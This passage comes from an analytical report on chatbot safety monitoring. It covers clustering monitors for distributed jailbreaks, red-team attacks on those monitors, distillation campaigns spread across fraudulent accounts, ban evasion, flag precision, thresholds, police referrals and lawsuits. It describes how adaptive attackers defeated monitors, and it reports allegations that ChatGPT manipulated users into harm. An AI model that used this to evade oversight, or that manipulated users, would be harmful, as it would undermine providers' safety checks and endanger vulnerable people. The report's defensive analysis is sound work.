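The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing 3.1% of harmless conversations. With 100, it caught 85% and wrongly refused 4.3%. A large service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a 4.3% rate would mean wrongly refusing 43,000 of every million harmless conversations. The results support the method, but these settings would refuse too many harmless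 conversations for a public chatbot.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, whose scores and clusters they could inspect. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as distributed attacks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak in new sessions, even after switching identities, and the second model could read several of these variants together.

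The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This is good evidence that a record covering several accounts can reveal persistence that a longer conversation doesn't. However, six people working on the same exercises for two months probably repeat themselves more than strangers on a public service would. Someone who makes only two or three attempts also leaves very little to cluster.

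### Adapted attackers and harmless crowds

In a November 2026 test, Sabolić and colleagues found that clustering monitors largely stopped known automated searches, but that attackers who adapted to the monitors' design succeeded. Clustering therefore can't replace message-level classifiers, which can still block a harmful request when a monitor fails to connect it to others.

Monitors must also distinguish coordinated campaigns from crowds of harmless users, a problem Khilar measured on real chatbot traffic in October 2026. The study concerns companies that copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts, but a provider looking for jailbreaks faces the same difficulty. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns spread over 50 accounts. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with related queries caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100%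 of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

The group monitor detected coordination, whatever its purpose. When harmless users ran a standard set of maths problems through the model from three or ten accounts, they set off the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as the real campaigns did. A company might run such a test to compare chatbots before buying one.

When harmless groups send queries that look just like a campaign's, a cap on false alarms limits how many such campaigns a monitor can catch, however good its software is. Suppose such a harmless group appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks. It can then catch at most α/π of these campaigns. With π at 10% and α at 1%, the maximum is 10%. If the monitor caught half of the campaigns, it would also flag half of the harmless groups, because it can't tell the two apart, and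 would raise a false alarm in 5% of weeks.

Detection also depends on the attackers' share of accounts. In Khilar's main tests, the campaign controlled 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When its share was 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, so the high detection rates don't carry over to a large service.

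Grouping users by what they write seems especially unsuitable for conversations about self-harm. Many people in crisis describe their feelings in similar words, and a monitor could misclassify them as one persistent attacker. If it then refused requests from the whole group, each person would get a worse reply because of what strangers had written, when only their own history is relevant.

Even a correct refusal is hard to justify to the user when the evidence comes from other accounts, because the provider can't show it without revealing other people's messages. To collect that evidence, the provider also has to keep excerpts of messages from many people who have done nothing wrong.

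### Bans and account switching

Providers can also link accounts by payment details, devices, internet addresses and timing. These links work well alongside clustering. Starting with 30% of a campaign's accounts already identified, Khilar used query patterns to find 96% to 100% of all its accounts. This is a best case because it assumes that the provider knows the campaign's size and has ideal thresholds.

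Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a regular user could easily reach. A single prompt could look harmless, but the pattern became clear when tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other technical records, and in one case the accounts also shared payment methods.

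Bans alone did little to stop them because "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place," the company wrote. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Banning everyone in such a network would also cut off people who had no part in the campaign, although their access was also unauthorized.

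An individual can also evade a ban. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account for violating its usage policy. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police statements in AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the shooter had used a second account despite a system meant to detect banned users who return. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and promised to strengthen the system.

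The letter doesn't describe what the shooter did with the second account, so the case isn't evidence that she used it to get harmful information. It does show that a ban can leave a provider knowing less about a user. If the provider doesn't recognize someone who returns with a new account, safeguards that rely on earlier chats have to start without them.

Bans can harm legitimate users. On 8 November 2026, many people reported that OpenAI had closed their ChatGPT accounts without warning, including subscribers who paid $200 a month. Some lost access to their chat history and work, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 每经网. OpenAI's support team referred users to the appeal process without explaining the closures. These reports come from the users themselves, and some of the bans may have been justified.

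*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a clearer mistake. OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works), then restored the account with an apology after 11 days. Security researchers are especially exposed to such errors because their ordinary work resembles an attack.

### Identity checks and their costs

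Making accounts harder to create addresses the weakness that Blacklight's designers pointed out. 机器之心 reports that around 2 November, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. Such limits make repeated attempts more expensive. If a monitor bans each account after ten attempts and a new one costs $20, 100 attempts cost $200. That would discourage a bored teenager, but not a company trying to copy a model. A limit on paid accounts also doesn't restrict free ones, and it can block families or small offices that share a computer.

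Checking identity documents would make it harder for a banned user to return, but it would also link each user's legal name to everything they type. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they are ashamed, or because a violent partner might find out, may stop using it if they have to show a passport. People without suitable documents would lose access.

A provider can reduce these drawbacks by asking for proof of identity only where the extra access justifies it. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudulent users exploited most. A similar rule could require verification for the information attackers want most, such as detailed help with hacking tools or dangerous biology, while still letting people have ordinary conversations or ask for help in a crisis without giving their names.

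## Setting alarm thresholds and acting on a flag

Someone whom a monitor flags by mistake can face an identity check, a ban or a report to the police. How often this happens depends on the monitor's error rates, but even more on how rare the behaviour is.

### Why most flags for rare behaviour are wrong

Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which few of the detectors described so far can match. If a share π of users belong to the group it looks for, the share of its flags that are right is

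precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.01(1 − π))

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 12% of the detector's flags would be correct. If one user in 100,000 were seeking a weapon, only 0.09% of flags for that would be correct, or about 1,100 false alarms for each correct flag.

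The table shows both cases for a million users, before and after a second review that keeps 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 95% of the wrong ones.

| Per million users | Signs of suicidal planning | Seeking a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,500 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 0.09% |
| Correct flags after review | 1,215 | 8 |
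| Wrong flags after review | 499 | 500 |
| Share right after review | 71% | 1.6% |

The second review makes the self-harm flags fairly reliable, but 98% of the weapon flags are still wrong. For half of the weapon flags to be right, the reviewers could let through only one false alarm in about 1,200. The review also dismisses some true cases, so overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

These figures assume that the second review can correct the first stage's mistakes. If both stages read only the same alarming paragraph from a crime novel, they may both misjudge it. A reviewer who can also read the earlier chapters is much more likely to judge it correctly, so a user's history may be more useful in the second review than in the first detector.

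The share of correct flags also depends on the unit the detector scores. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so if the same detector scored single messages, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, and that small measurement differences have a large effect on the reported rates of such rare events. If a company counted this detector's flags without correcting for false alarms, it would report that 1.1% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, more than seven times the true rate.

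People can't review every flag at this scale. If a million users a week are 0.15% of the total, the service has roughly 700 million weekly users, and the detector would flag nearly eight million of them. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 16,500 full-time staff. A large provider needs either a much stricter threshold for human review or another automated stage before human review.

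### Matching the threshold to the action

Whether a flag is reliable enough depends on what the provider does next, just as the right answer to a rephrased request depended on the possible harm. Let b be the good done by acting on a correct flag, and h the harm done by acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the flag is right exceeds

h / (h + b)

Suppose showing a hotline number to someone at risk does 50 times as much good as showing it to anyone else does harm. The provider should show it whenever the chance that the user is at risk is above 2%, so a detector whose flags are right 12% of the time is good enough. If a mistaken suspension does as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold rises to 50%, so the provider should suspend nobody before the second review.

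These ratios are hypothetical, and the stakes can reverse the conclusion. Withholding one dangerous detail from 1,100 honest people may be worthwhile if it stops one person from building a weapon that could kill many. Banning all 1,100 or reporting them to the police would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

The rule also applies to each flag, not to the average. If 71% of flags are right overall, the strongest might be right 95% of the time and the weakest 10%. A provider should therefore check how many of the flags just above a proposed threshold are right. It can set several thresholds on one score, with a low one for a gentler reply and a high one for a ban.

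### Caution, crisis resources and delay

The mildest response is for the model to answer more carefully. OpenAI uses safety summaries to do this across chats, and reports that they increased safe replies in its own tests. The main risk is over-refusal, which is hard to correct because users may never learn why they got a guarded answer.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced some limits that don't depend on detecting harmful intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. It will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Because the first limit applies to everyone, it covers attackers who hide their purpose, and users gain nothing by rewording their reason for asking. But historians and journalists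 will also get less detail. The limit for teenagers still depends on a system that estimates users' ages, and adults it misclassifies have to verify their age through an outside company.

The threshold for offering crisis resources can be low because a mistaken referral does little harm. Missed cases are the greater concern, and *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that some content had got past OpenAI's blocks because a classifier underestimated its severity. ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and an international directory elsewhere. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its updates had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its self-harm policy, but this doesn't measure whether anyone called a hotline or was safer afterwards.

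Delay can be as light as suggesting a break, as ChatGPT does during very long sessions. Under the October changes, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. The case for delay rests on research into impulsive crises, and OpenAI has published no results for these measures. An account pause is harder to get around than the end of one chat, but it also removes a place where the person might have calmed down.

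### Human review and trusted contacts

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flagged accounts. Trained staff review the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, act on a policy violation or escalate it. The most serious cases then get a more detailed investigation based on structured criteria.

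Reviewers make mistakes and disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether chatbot replies to people in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a user is dangerous is a different task and probably no easier. Review also exposes private conversations to staff, and if the first detector is imprecise, most of those conversations will come from people who pose no danger.

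For self-harm, OpenAI can also alert the user's Trusted Contact, who must have accepted the role within a week of being invited. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. OpenAI explains that if the team agrees the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and no chat transcript.

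This is a sensible design for an uncertain flag. The user chose the contact in advance, a person checks each alert, and a mistaken message reveals much less than a transcript would. The message still discloses that self-harm came up, though, and the chosen contact may be part of the problem.

The feature may help few people if few know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a new user who signed up without ChatGPT telling her about it. When she asked about it directly, the voice version first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If 5% of people at risk have set up a contact, the feature can reach at most 5% of them, however good the detector is.

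The evidence that letting users name a contact helps is indirect. Human connection protects against suicide, and participants in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But the psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, which could make them reluctant to name anyone. Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

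Parents with linked accounts can receive similar alerts about a teenager, and since July 2026 OpenAI also notifies them if it closes the teenager's account over violence. The failed alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test show that such a system needs outside checks.

### Suspension and referral to the police

When OpenAI confirms a serious violation, it aims to revoke access immediately, close the user's other accounts and prevent them from opening new ones. Users can evade a suspension, and some may be suspended by mistake. Suspension is especially risky for someone in crisis, who would lose the conversation and any crisis resources that came with it.

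Police referral is the most severe step. OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how much depends on this last threshold. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's posts and about a dozen staff reviewed them before the company closed the shooter's first account, but the company didn't tell the police. A more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision, because the system had already flagged the posts.

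OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new rules. A threshold loose enough to catch that account will also catch other people, and OpenAI hasn't reported how many.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI published the total without figures for earlier quarters, a breakdown by country or type of threat, or a count of arrests or charges. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Two hundred referrals in three months is about one for every 3.5 million weekly users, so the threshold is evidently high, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate its precision or recall.

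In one of the two examples that OpenAI linked to, a Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man.

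A referral can also do harm even without an arrest. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, a law firm suing OpenAI, cites the company's concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person.

### What the law requires

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

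From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret because, with the detector in the table, 88% of referrals would go to people outside the group at risk, and an operator could double its total by making the detector worse. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but sets no minimum recall or precision.

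New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Neither law requires them to contact the police or a relative.

Reporting threats against others is mostly voluntary in the United States. Federal law allows communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't oblige them to. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether that rule covers private chatbot conversations.

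Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR in September 2026 that the only people looking at safety systems are those who profit from them. Marple wants an independent authority over AI companies. A legal duty to report threats would remove some of the companies' discretion, but if the law punished only missed threats, companies would have a strong reason to report weak ones.

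### What the lawsuits allege

Many other lawsuits followed the Raine family's. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 cases against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, most of them involving ChatGPT. After that count, on 2 September 2026, 30 people who were present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting also filed complaints. All the claims below are allegations.

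The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators identified the shooter as a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs blame, had no part in the decision. The plaintiffs in one of the suits filed in April also argue that OpenAI failed to act on the shooter's second account, according to Michigan Public (2026), though OpenAI says it hadn't yet found that account.

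A woman suing OpenAI over stalking makes a similar claim about an ignored warning. According to Edelson PC (2026), which represents her, she alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce false psychological reports about her, and that OpenAI's safety system had already flagged him. The same firm is suing Google on behalf of the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide. The father alleges that Gemini drew his son into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack.

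Other plaintiffs describe danger that would be much harder to flag. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, says he had no history of mental health problems. The complaint alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If that is accurate, a detector for stated intentions might have found nothing until very late. Two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis. In both sets of claims, the alleged danger comes from the chatbot's replies, which a monitor that reads only the user's messages would miss.

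The states' cases rest mainly on consumer protection. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and its attorney general is separately conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or themselves. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona also challenges the product's design, including simulated compassion that the state says encourages long use. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

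These suits could make it legally safer for a company to flag fewer people, if courts hold it liable for ignoring its own flags, or more people, if courts hold it liable for failing to detect danger. A company can reduce both risks by deciding in advance what staff must do at each flag level, then recording whether they did it.

### Appeals and records

OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions. An appeal can correct a mistake only if the user knows roughly what the company believes they did, and someone other than the original reviewer should decide it. Appeals work for suspensions, but they come too late to prevent a police visit and don't help someone who doesn't know they were flagged. More severe and less reversible actions therefore need more checking beforehand.

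The record of a flag should include the user's messages, the model's replies, the detector's score, the threshold at the time, each reviewer's reasons, and the name of whoever made the final decision. Such a record could help settle a dispute like the one over Tumbler Ridge, and it would address the Brazilian lawyer's objection about missing replies. Records this sensitive need a fixed deletion date and tight limits on access. When reviewers dismiss a flag, the provider could delete the conversation and keep only the score and outcome, although this would make it harder to check later whether the dismissal was right.

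### Measuring whether the system works

Missed cases are the hardest errors to count because nobody has flagged them. In the self-harm example, the detector misses 150 of the nearly 989,000 people it doesn't flag, or about one in 6,600, so reviewing a random 10,000 of them would find one or two. An evaluator can find more by sampling heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this, and can use a smaller random sample to look for dangers the detector doesn't recognize at all. Sampling won't work for weapon seekers, because the detector misses only one per million users. Testers would have to create accounts and imitate attackers instead.

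Wrongly flagged users are easier to count, but a provider should count them separately for each action, because a 30% error rate would be excellent for hotline banners but alarming for police referrals. The share of successful appeals is a poor substitute for this count, since many people never appeal. Checking a random sample of flags would also show whether novelists, nurses or speakers of particular languages account for a large share of the mistakes.

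Time to detection includes the time from the first sign to the flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to an action. OpenAI's one-hour aim for Trusted Contact covers only part of this. An average can hide the worst delays, so a provider should also report how long the slowest 5% of cases took and separately count the cases it never detected.

The last measure is whether people stop seeking help. Someone who gets a cold reply or an unwanted alert may say less next time, so the number of flags would fall even if the danger remained. A provider could test for this by comparing users who scored just above a threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the action taken, so that action probably caused any difference in how many later return or mention their distress again. Some who stop writing may have found better help elsewhere, so the provider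 would also need to ask a sample of willing users what happened.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats ended automatically or the error rate of its age estimates.
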